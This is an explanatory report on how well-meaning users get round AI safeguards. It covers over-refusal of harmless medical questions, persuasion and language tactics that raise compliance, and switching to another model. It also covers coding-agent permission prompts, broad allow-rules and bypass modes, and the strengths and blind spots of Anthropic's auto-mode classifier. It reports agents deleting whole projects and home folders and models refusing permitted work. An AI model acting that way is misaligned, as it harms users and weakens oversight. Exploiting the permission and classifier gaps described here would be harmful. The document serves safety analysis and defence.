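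An honest user could write either version because it was true. The nursing student really does have an exam, but one exam-style answer contained a made-up and dangerous dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for a six-month-old baby. A patient who had misunderstood a doctor might sincerely report the wrong advice. In one test, a user described a seizure that had lasted more than five minutes, and the model's answer was to follow the doctor's supposed advice and stay at home. An honest user is more likely to act on that answer, which makes it more dangerous.

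The percentages depend heavily on the judge. Buskila also used two simpler automated judges, and all three gave the same verdict on only 36.1% of answers. All three gave the exam version a higher rate than the plain question, but one gave the doctor version a lower rate than the plain question (7.5% against 12.9%), so the exam result is better supported than the doctor result.

An answer can break the rules without being harmful. When the model correctly warned against taking warfarin with ibuprofen, the warning counted as a failure because Google wants the model to leave that judgement to a clinician. The test also covered only one small model, in English, with questions written from templates. The model ran on a single computer without the extra filters a company might add, so the results don't show how ChatGPT or Gemini would respond.

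### Ordinary persuasion

People who want help from a chatbot may also flatter it, mention an expert or build up to the difficult question. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven such tactics, drawn from the psychology of persuasion, in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances, and compared each persuasive prompt with a similar one without the persuasive element. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, tactic and prompt version, or 126,000 in total.

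Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% on average. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came when the model had first answered an easier request of the same kind. Praise raised compliance much less, from 19% to 26%.

Some of this could happen without any plan to persuade. A chemistry student may work up from simple questions to difficult ones, and many people thank a chatbot out of habit. But having answered an earlier question is probably not enough by itself to make a model more willing to answer the next one. In Jordan's experiment, answering a harmless factual question first made all nine models less willing to answer the opinion question that followed. The effect Meincke and colleagues found may depend on the earlier request being similar to the later one.

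Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, so the 35.3% starting point isn't a normal rate for drug requests. Jordan also points out that GPT-5 mini rated the answers, including its own, and that partial answers earned some credit. Two human raters' scores agreed fairly well with the automated ones.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported that a persuasive prompt more than doubled the odds of an unsafe answer, but on average the odds slightly less than doubled. It also presented newer models as harder to persuade. In an earlier study of GPT-4o mini, persuasion had a much larger effect, raising compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. But that study included an easier request, which was to insult the user, so the newer models' resistance may not fully explain the difference.

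### Writing in another language

A Swahili speaker can get around a chatbot's safeguards unintentionally, just by writing in Swahili, because the model's safety training is weaker in that language. In 2023, Deng and colleagues distinguished this from the intentional case, in which an attacker translates a harmful request to exploit the weaker training. People who speak only Swahili have no other way to use the chatbot.

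The models of 2023 are long out of date, and recent evidence on refusals shows a different pattern. *HealMed* (2026) measured how often four models refused medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, German or Spanish, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. A Zulu speaker would therefore have had a reason to switch to English rather than away from it. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, refused only 0.06% of questions across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

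These figures cover refusals of ordinary medical questions, so they don't show whether current models still give more harmful answers in Swahili or Zulu than in English. Neither do Jordan's opinion questions or Buskila's medical questions, which were all in English.

### Switching to another model

If none of this works, the student can open another chatbot, which requires no skill at rephrasing and may be the most effective step. Someone whose question about a rare disease was refused by Fable 5 could have asked GPT-5, which refused none of the RareBench questions. The models differ less on FalseReject, but Haiku 4.5 still refused about three times as many of its harmless prompts as Gemini 3 Flash did.

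A dishonest person can switch models as easily as an honest one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported on people with little biology experience who worked on difficult biology problems, some of whom had access to several models. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible uses in both research and weapons. They were doing tasks the researchers had set, so the study was also a test of well-meaning users.

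That percentage comes from the participants' own reports and doesn't show whether they received few refusals or got past many. The models were also mostly from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The high refusal rates in *RefusalBench* and for Fable 5 suggest that at least some newer models are stricter about biology. But a strict model protects much less if another capable model will answer the same question.

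### Curiosity, play and frustration

Much of what people call jailbreaking began as a hobby. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave, including researchers, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm, for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). The interviewers concluded that the activity was not malicious, and that people did it out of curiosity and for fun, with some concern about the harm the models could do. They had recruited people active in public discussions of jailbreaks, then people those participants suggested, and anyone with a criminal purpose would have had good reason not to take part.

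Grosse and Ebert studied a broader group and found a similar mix of reasons. Of the people who had tried to get past a refusal, 129 did it to explore what the chatbot could do, 121 for entertainment and 120 to get specific information. People could give more than one reason. Men were overrepresented among those who had tried.

The survey can't show how common frustration is, because it wasn't among the three motives the questionnaire offered. Two people wrote in other reasons, and both sound like complaints about false refusals. One was the author with the gory scene. The other wrote that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Frustrated people may also have chosen "specific information", an answer that fits both the nursing student and the poisoner.

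Grosse and Ebert relied on people's memories, and Inie and colleagues relied on interviews and demonstrations. Logs of real chats would be better evidence because they would contain the original request, the refusal and whatever the user sent next. Researchers could then judge whether the original request was acceptable.

False refusals cause workarounds in the sense that users reword a question to get past a refusal only after being refused. The form of the refusal also seems to matter. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users either escalate or stop when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word.

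But the survey's link between refusals and workarounds can also run in the opposite direction. Someone who enjoys testing a chatbot's limits will send it requests that it ought to refuse, so they already want to get around the safeguard before they meet a refusal. Frequent users might also meet more refusals and know more ways past them, without either causing the other. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to have tried a workaround, although this didn't hold when Grosse and Ebert considered several characteristics together.

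About half of the people who had tried to get past a refusal wanted specific information. False refusals explain this motive more naturally than the others. A false refusal probably often leads users to try again immediately. There is much less evidence that it creates a lasting habit, such as saving phrases that work or switching permanently to a more permissive chatbot.

A company could test whether false refusals are the main reason users try to get around safeguards. It would reduce false refusals for a randomly chosen group of users and compare their later behaviour with everyone else's. If false refusals are the main cause, that group should make fewer attempts to get past the remaining refusals, including the justified ones. People who do it for fun would probably carry on as before.

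## Approval prompts and permission settings in coding agents

A permission prompt is easier to get past than a refusal because "yes" is one of the options, so the user doesn't even have to retype a question. Programmers who want a coding agent to get on with a job can press yes without reading the prompt, save a rule that stops it from appearing again, or turn prompts off.

### How a coding agent asks

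A coding agent is a language model inside a program, the harness, which carries out the commands that the model writes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that was standard until August 2026. In that mode, as Anthropic describes it, each command goes through roughly these steps:

1. The model writes a command, for example to run a project's tests.
2. The harness compares the text of the command with the user's saved rules, which can forbid a command, require a question or allow it. A rule that forbids a command overrides one that allows it.
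3. If no rule applies, the harness runs commands that it recognises as read-only, such as listing files, and asks the user about most others.
4. The user sees the command and can answer "yes", "yes, and don't ask again" for similar commands, or "no".
5. After a yes, the harness runs the command and gives the result to the model, which writes the next one.

A session can include hundreds of these steps, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* by Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026). One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that answering every request would cancel out the time an agent saves, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

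The prompt also gives the user little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show one line of raw command. If that line runs a script called setup.py, the user learns the script's name but not what it does, so even somebody who reads every prompt may be guessing.

### Approving by reflex

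Users develop approval fatigue because they answer yes to nearly every prompt. After 50 harmless commands, the next one looks much like the others, and the user has learned that pressing yes keeps the work moving.

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, and let them choose more than one answer. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write files, delete files or gain higher privileges.

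Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. This was common even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, at 61%, compared with 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reading the approval prompts, because a command that deletes a folder or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

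Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and answer more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Rules that allow almost anything

Answering "yes, and don't ask again" to a command in Claude Code saves an allow-rule, which applies to later sessions in the same project. Users can also write these rules by hand. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text, so a small change in the wording can make a rule far broader:

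| Allow-rule | What runs without a question |
|---|---|
| **git log \*** | Commands that show the project's history |
| **git \*** | Every command in Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, including those that discard work |
| **python \*** | Any program written in Python |
| **\*** | Any command |

In practice, the Python rule allows almost as much as the last one, though it looks much narrower. Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions it receives. The rule accepts any command that starts with "python", so those instructions could delete a folder, read saved passwords, send files to a website or start another program.

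Even if a user forbids the computer's ordinary delete command, a coding agent can still delete the same files with a Python script. The harness compares text, and the script doesn't use the forbidden command. In public reports about coding agents, Zhong and colleagues repeatedly found this kind of problem, where different commands have the same effect or one command has several.

People write such broad rules for an understandable reason. An agent analysing data may write a slightly different Python command every time, so a rule for one exact command would save hardly any clicks. The user wants to let the agent run the analysis but has no short way to write that as a rule.

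Allow-rules are standing workarounds, and a team that stores its permission settings alongside its code passes them on to new colleagues.

### Turning the checks off

Claude Code also has a bypass mode, which runs nearly every command without asking for approval. Programmers often call this sort of setting "YOLO mode", short for "you only live once". Anthropic's *Permission modes* tells people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where a mistake can't damage the rest of the computer.

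The first time someone enables bypass mode, they see a warning with a prompt to accept responsibility for what happens. After they accept, the warning doesn't appear in later sessions. A project's shared settings can't start a session in bypass mode, which protects colleagues who didn't choose it.

Rules that forbid a command still apply, and the harness still prompts the user before a deletion that it detects is aimed at a critical location, such as the user's home folder. But Anthropic has since added a setting that removes this prompt too, for environments whose contents the user doesn't need to keep.

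The best collection of accidents comes from Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about 13 coding agents. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest possible attacks or weaknesses. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31.

In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Other reports in the collection describe similar mistakes with severe results, though not all of them involved disabled checks. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also the symbol for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. Where the reports made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent.

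These 290 reports can't show how much turning off the checks adds to the risk. People write about a lost hard drive but rarely about a session where nothing went wrong, and nobody knows the total number of sessions.

### Anthropic's usage data

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people use its approval prompts and permission settings. The 93% figure below comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and the rest come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

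| Figure | What it describes | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **93%, later 97%** | Permission prompts that users approved | Whether a few heavy users account for most of the prompts |
| **39%** | Plans that users rejected | How many rejections were requests for changes |
| **49.5%** | Active command-line users who had made an allow-rule by hand, as of June | Who counts as active |
| **5% and 43%** | People whose rules allow any command, or any command for an interpreter such as Python | Whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules |
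| **62%** | Users who had ever bypassed the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a command | How many had done each |
| **25%** | Interactive sessions that started with checks bypassed | How many people this involves, and how many were working in isolated environments |

It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who had made a rule had made one that allows nearly anything. If they are shares of those with rules, about 24% of active users had made such a rule. Even the lower figure would mean that many people see prompts for minor commands while the most powerful ones run without one.

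The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 shows a dangerous command. A reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

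People also reject commands for reasons unrelated to danger. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Someone could therefore reject 3% of prompts to correct misunderstandings and still approve every dangerous command.

The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. Before starting a larger job, Claude Code can present a plan in ordinary language, and users reject 39% of these plans. This shows that people do push back when they can see what the agent intends, but many of the rejections are probably requests for edits, because the option to reject a plan invites the user to say what should change. Rejecting a plan also involves judging the best way to do a job, whereas the decision on most single commands is obvious.

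The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't establish that users became less careful. The agents may have improved, or people may have used allow-rules to remove different kinds of prompts. The figures also may not apply to other products, which ask for approval at different points. When Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor edited project files without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked first.

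### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether people notice danger in permission prompts, which an approval rate can't show. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

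The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model called a classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
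|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone. One reason is that people stopped only 5.2% of the commands the classifier missed (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked (137 of 937).

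That result applies to reviewers as inattentive as the average tester. A more careful reviewer who caught half of the classifier's 116 misses would have raised detection to about 94.5%.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, though people who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the overall result, since testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Some probably didn't understand the command, and others may never have been reading the prompts.

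The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are. The testers were paid to work in an artificial environment on code they had no stake in, so approving a bad command would not have harmed them. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read commands more closely, especially on an important project.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agent work longer without stopping. Its report doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of harmless ones that the testers and the classifier rejected in the same sessions. A detection rate is incomplete without that number, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

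People were much more alert in an independent randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Those who answered a prompt for each action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones.

The difference is probably due largely to how often something was wrong. Participants in the independent experiment saw seven overreaching actions in a short session devoted to supervising an agent. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command during other work, which is closer to ordinary programming. Together, the two figures suggest that people can spot many bad actions when they are looking for them, but neither measures how often programmers catch dangerous commands on their own projects.

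The independent experiment also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. In the first 100 submissions, participants who wrote four rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered each prompt. Only 16 people in that sample had written rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer choice for people who were turning off permission checks so the agent could work on long tasks. Some of Anthropic's customers wanted something similar. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had already begun building a filter that approved about 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person.

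Auto mode applies the user's own rules first, with some exceptions. Most read-only actions and edits to project files then go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which runs a quick check and, if that check blocks the action, a longer one. If the longer check also blocks it, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also left out the files and web pages that the agent reads, because they might contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

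Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, including those that allow any command, any Python command or any script run by a package manager. Otherwise, the commands most able to cause damage would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, still apply.

The suspended rules take effect again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Someone who switches to manual mode to be more careful with a delicate job may therefore get less protection. If an old rule allows any Python command, those commands will run without a classifier check or a prompt.

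In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Approving the command restarts auto mode. The commands in these prompts are likely to be riskier than average, since they follow repeated blocks, but the prompts are also rare enough that the user may pay them more attention.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and later versions of Claude Code extended this to every plan. People who had already chosen another mode kept it, although the program might prompt them once about switching. In late October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

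### Errors in auto mode

The classifier is weakest at determining what the user has agreed to. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

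This resembles the mistake that Liang and colleagues found in agents' notes, where permission to skip one trivial check became a general preference. The opposite error, losing an instruction, can happen too. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything yet, the classifier will enforce this only while the message remains in the conversation. In a long session, the harness may drop the message when it shortens the conversation.

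The classifier's second check makes auto mode less annoying but also less strict. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the quick check alone missed 6.6% of overreach cases, while the full process missed 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer false alarms. Frequent false alarms might have driven users back to bypass mode.

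Anthropic said in March that switching to auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skipped all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. In an August post, it made a stronger case for auto mode by comparing its classifier with typical users, most of whom aren't that careful. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

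### Flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

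These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode causes less harm overall. For example, if people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 4,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions (6.3% of 1,000) and 96 auto mode sessions (2.4% of 4,000). Auto mode would have a lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions but more harmful sessions in total. Anthropic didn't publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

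Users also chose their own mode, and some keep manual approval for their riskiest work. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on live systems, to check each action himself. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works well. But auto mode sessions may be longer and give the agent more chances to do damage, which would make the comparison unfair to auto mode.

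### Independent tests

The independent studies report worse results for auto mode, but they test it on much harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target or the acceptable risk vague. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the agent's actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never saw. Of the actions it did see, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately used ambiguous requests. The study also dates from April, before Anthropic changed the classifier.

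A classifier can miss destructive behaviour when the command itself looks harmless. In an October study, *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid such behaviour inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm resulted in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with an agent that had no approval step. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier and ran the unprotected agent in a different harness, so the figures don't measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

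They also built an alternative system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and then shows an AI reviewer what changed. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with this system, keeping the same agent and reviewing model, the rate of harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. This suggests that the classifier failed more because it lacked information than because it was too lenient, although the researchers designed the test to expose this weakness.

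OpenAI's Codex also has an automatic reviewer, but by default it reviews only requests to act outside the project's workspace, so it would not have reviewed most of the harms in these tests. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, compared the two products on attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review.

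Auto mode itself accounts for little of that result. With all checks bypassed, the attacks still succeeded against recent Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the comparison. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents, said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

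Hidden harm is just as hard for a person to catch. In one task designed by Wu, Chen and colleagues, a user asked the agent to update a database by running "make migrate". The command also deleted three tables of data, and auto mode allowed it. A person answering a permission prompt would have seen only the command the user had requested.

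## Threat models and the law on foreseeable misuse

Security teams usually begin a threat model with an adversary. They define the adversary's goals, skill and resources, such as time, money and spare accounts. For a chatbot with extensive chemistry knowledge, they might imagine a graduate student with a grudge, a few thousand dollars and six months to spare. They then list the ways the adversary might get past the safeguards and check that each one is hard enough. Most threat models therefore have no obvious place for a user who asks for a database update and loses three tables of data.

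Almost every entry changes when the person has no harmful goal:

| | Attacker | Well-meaning user |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | An answer that makes harm possible | A finished job, a familiar character or an afternoon without interruptions |
| **Skill** | Knows techniques or looks for them | Often none, and may not know the safeguard exists |
| **Resources** | Time, money and several accounts | Months of saved memories, long chats and daily use |
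| **Stops when** | The harmful answer works | The answer is good enough |
| **Likely victim** | Other people | Often the user |

The well-meaning user's resources are the easiest to overlook, because a tester's new account has no stored memories, persona file or permission rules left over from earlier use.

A threat model can also cover users who mean no harm, such as a tired programmer or someone grieving who uses a companion chatbot, but only if the team that writes it thinks to include them.

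OpenAI's two-page summary *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes policies and detection systems for misuse and, separately, safety routing for people in acute distress. OpenAI also plans to give users the under-18 version of ChatGPT when it isn't confident of their age, which would protect a teenager who never mentions being 15. The company therefore plans for users who mean no harm, but mainly as people who need help. The summary doesn't discuss users who get around that help, and it mentions saved memory only as a feature that parents can turn off for a teenager.

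OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, has a narrower scope. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its examples of safeguards are grouped into those for malicious users and those for a model that pursues its own goals. Leaving out well-meaning users is reasonable at that scale, since someone who skips a warning is unlikely to cause that much harm. The omission matters more if a company treats this kind of framework as a complete account of the risks.

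### Adding up the harm

A rough sum shows when each group deserves more attention:

expected harm = people × encounters × chance of bypass × chance that a bypass causes harm × severity

An encounter is any occasion when the safeguard should act, whether or not the user notices. An attack success rate estimates only the chance of bypass, and only for the harmful requests in the test.

All the numbers in this example are invented. They describe one year of use of a popular chatbot:

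| | Well-meaning users | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 10 million | 100 |
| **Encounters per person** | 20 | 50 |
| **Chance of bypass** | 10% | 2% |
| **Bypasses** | 20 million | 100 |
| **Chance that a bypass causes harm** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Harmful events, on average** | 20,000 | 0.001 |
| **Severity of each** | $200 | $10 billion |
| **Expected harm** | **$4 million** | **$10 million** |

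In the table, attackers account for more expected harm than well-meaning users, although they make only one in every 200,000 bypasses. If the chance that an attacker's bypass leads to catastrophe were 1 in a million, the expected harm from attackers would fall to $1 million, less than that from well-meaning users. The two are equal at 1 in 250,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so people who agree about everything else in the table could still disagree about which group to worry about more.

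The total in the well-meaning users' column is just as sensitive to severity. If one in 1,000 of their 20,000 harmful events causes a death, 20 people die each year, which adds $200 million to the total at $10 million per life. An average of $200 may therefore be far too low for advice about medicines, even if it is right for lost files.

Averages also hide how often each kind of harm occurs. Well-meaning users cause harm every year, so a company can count the harms and see whether a change helps. Attackers cause no harm in about 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion of harm in the other. A cautious company might reasonably spend more on preventing that catastrophe than its expected cost alone would justify, because no one can undo it.

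The terms also affect one another. If a stricter filter refuses more harmless requests, users get more practice at rewording. If this raises their chance of getting past a justified refusal from 10% to 15%, their expected harm rises from $4 million to $6 million, unless the filter also catches enough new harmful requests to offset the increase. With a standing workaround, such as switching off permission prompts, the user makes one decision, but the chance of bypass is then 100% at every later encounter until the prompts are back on.

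### Do attackers already cover every route?

A security engineer might object that well-meaning users don't need separate attention. Any route they find by accident is also open to an attacker, who has more patience and a stronger motive. A team that finds and closes every route an attacker could use has therefore closed the well-meaning user's routes too. It also doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions, which a model can't do reliably.

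Some safeguards can reasonably ignore the user's intent. A model that must never explain how to make a nerve agent should refuse a sincere novelist as well as a poisoner. Both can get around safeguards by rewording a request, repeating it or switching to another chatbot.

However, the argument depends on closing every route, which no company has managed. Teams have to choose what to fix first, and an adversarial analysis ranks routes by how useful they are to an attacker. Months of sincere conversation are a slow and unreliable way to extract a dangerous recipe, so an attacker would probably prefer something quicker. But millions of ordinary users build up months of such conversation without trying. An attacker could invent hiking memories like Audrey's, but a tester has little reason to try this unless someone already suspects that harmless memories weaken refusals.

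Some failures are of no use to an attacker, such as when a person carelessly approves an action that deletes their own project. Testing only for attacks can therefore miss such failures. In tests of Anthropic's auto mode, no hidden attack succeeded, but the classifier missed some cases where an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

The remedies also differ, and the objection is weakest on this point. Against attackers, a company can ban accounts, watch for suspicious patterns and tighten filters. Banning a companion user for pasting in a persona file would be cruel and would probably send the user to another service. Tightening a filter that already blocks a nurse's legitimate questions gives the nurse another reason to try to get around it. A team that classifies these users as attackers will tend to choose remedies that work only on attackers.

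None of this shows that companies should do less adversarial testing. In the invented example, the attackers' column was larger. The objection supports adversarial testing, but it doesn't justify doing nothing else.

### How machine safety scores the temptation

Factory machine designers have had a way to analyse well-meaning users for years. It is in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 14119. The standard covers interlocking devices, the switches that stop a machine from running while its guard is open. One chapter is about designing machines so that workers have less motivation to defeat these devices.

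The final draft of that edition (ISO, 2024) defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses the device. The objects include coins, adhesive tape, string, wire and the screwdrivers that people need for the machine anyway. The threat model is therefore a worker in a hurry. The designer need not plan for a saboteur with special equipment, but can't dismiss the use of a coin and some tape as unforeseeable.

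IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers' body DGUV, developed the standard's method for judging how likely this is. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) (roughly, "the incentive to tamper with guards on machines") sets it out as a matrix:

1. The assessor lists every task in the machine's life, including setting it up, clearing jams and cleaning, along with the operating modes the machine offers for each.
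2. Taking one guard at a time, the assessor asks someone who knows the machine what bypassing that guard would gain for each task.
3. Each possible gain scores 0 for none, + for slight or ++ for clear.
4. The incentive for a task is low if there are no plus signs and present if there is at least one. It is high if workers can't do the task without a bypass, or do it in an operating mode that isn't allowed for it.
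5. The guard as a whole gets the worst result of any task.

In the last step, DGUV forbids averaging across tasks, even if a guard is no trouble on nine tasks and a nuisance only on the tenth, because workers don't always undo a bypass. Someone who tapes down a switch for a yearly adjustment may leave it taped for the rest of the year.

Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from a maker of safety equipment, shows the matrix with eleven possible gains. Some, such as speed and convenience, are obvious, but designers could easily miss others, such as better visibility, better audibility and less walking. Tomei's *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (2012) rewrites the same eleven as plain questions but suggests adding up the scores, since several small gains might together be enough to tempt someone. Under DGUV's stricter rule, a single plus sign calls for a closer look.

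If the assessor finds an incentive to defeat a guard, Pilz's flowchart has the designer first try to remove it, by changing the design or adding another operating mode. The designer makes the guard harder to defeat only if an incentive remains that they can't remove. For example, workers often need to see a machine moving while they set it up, which gives them a reason to defeat the guard. To remove that reason, *Preventing the defeating of protective devices* (Otto, 2019) recommends a setup mode that lets the machine run with the guard open. In this mode, automatic operation is off, and the machine moves only while the worker uses a special control, slowly if possible.

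The matrix has limits that its developers mostly acknowledge. It can't predict whether anyone will bypass a guard, because that also depends on the individual and on what managers tolerate. DGUV adds that if workers bypass a guard despite having little incentive to, the cause lies outside the machine's design. That may be true, but it makes the method hard to prove wrong.

Other researchers have built a longer version with 72 possible incentives. One of its testers, quoted in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, found it very useful and said the incentives changed a lot from one activity to another, but had trouble scoring those that had little to do with the activity. Such comments help improve the tool, but they aren't evidence that workers bypass fewer guards on machines designed with it.

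### Scoring permission prompts

The same matrix can describe the manual permission prompts in a coding agent. In this example, the user has no saved rules. The scores are plausible guesses, but a real assessor would get them from programmers who use the product.

| Task | Possible without a bypass? | Faster | Fewer interruptions | Less effort | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asking questions about the code** | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
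| **Fixing one line and running the tests** | Yes | + | + | 0 | Present |
| **Analysing data with many short scripts** | Yes | ++ | ++ | + | Present |
| **Changing a live database** | Yes | + | + | 0 | Present |
| **Running a long job overnight** | No | – | – | – | High |
| **The prompts as a whole** | | | | | **High** |

Questions about the code score zero because the agent can usually read files without asking. The overnight job gets no scores because the first prompt would stop the work until the user wakes up, and neither training nor stern wording would change that.

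Four of the five tasks can be done with the prompts on, so an average would have hidden the one that can't. That worst case matters for the same reason as the taped switch. The programmer turns the prompts off for the overnight job, and they are still off the next morning, when the agent changes the live database without asking.

DGUV's approach would be to provide a safe mode for the overnight job before trying to make the prompts harder to switch off. The job could run in an isolated copy of the project, much as a machine can run slowly while its guard is open. Auto mode is another attempt to provide a safe mode.

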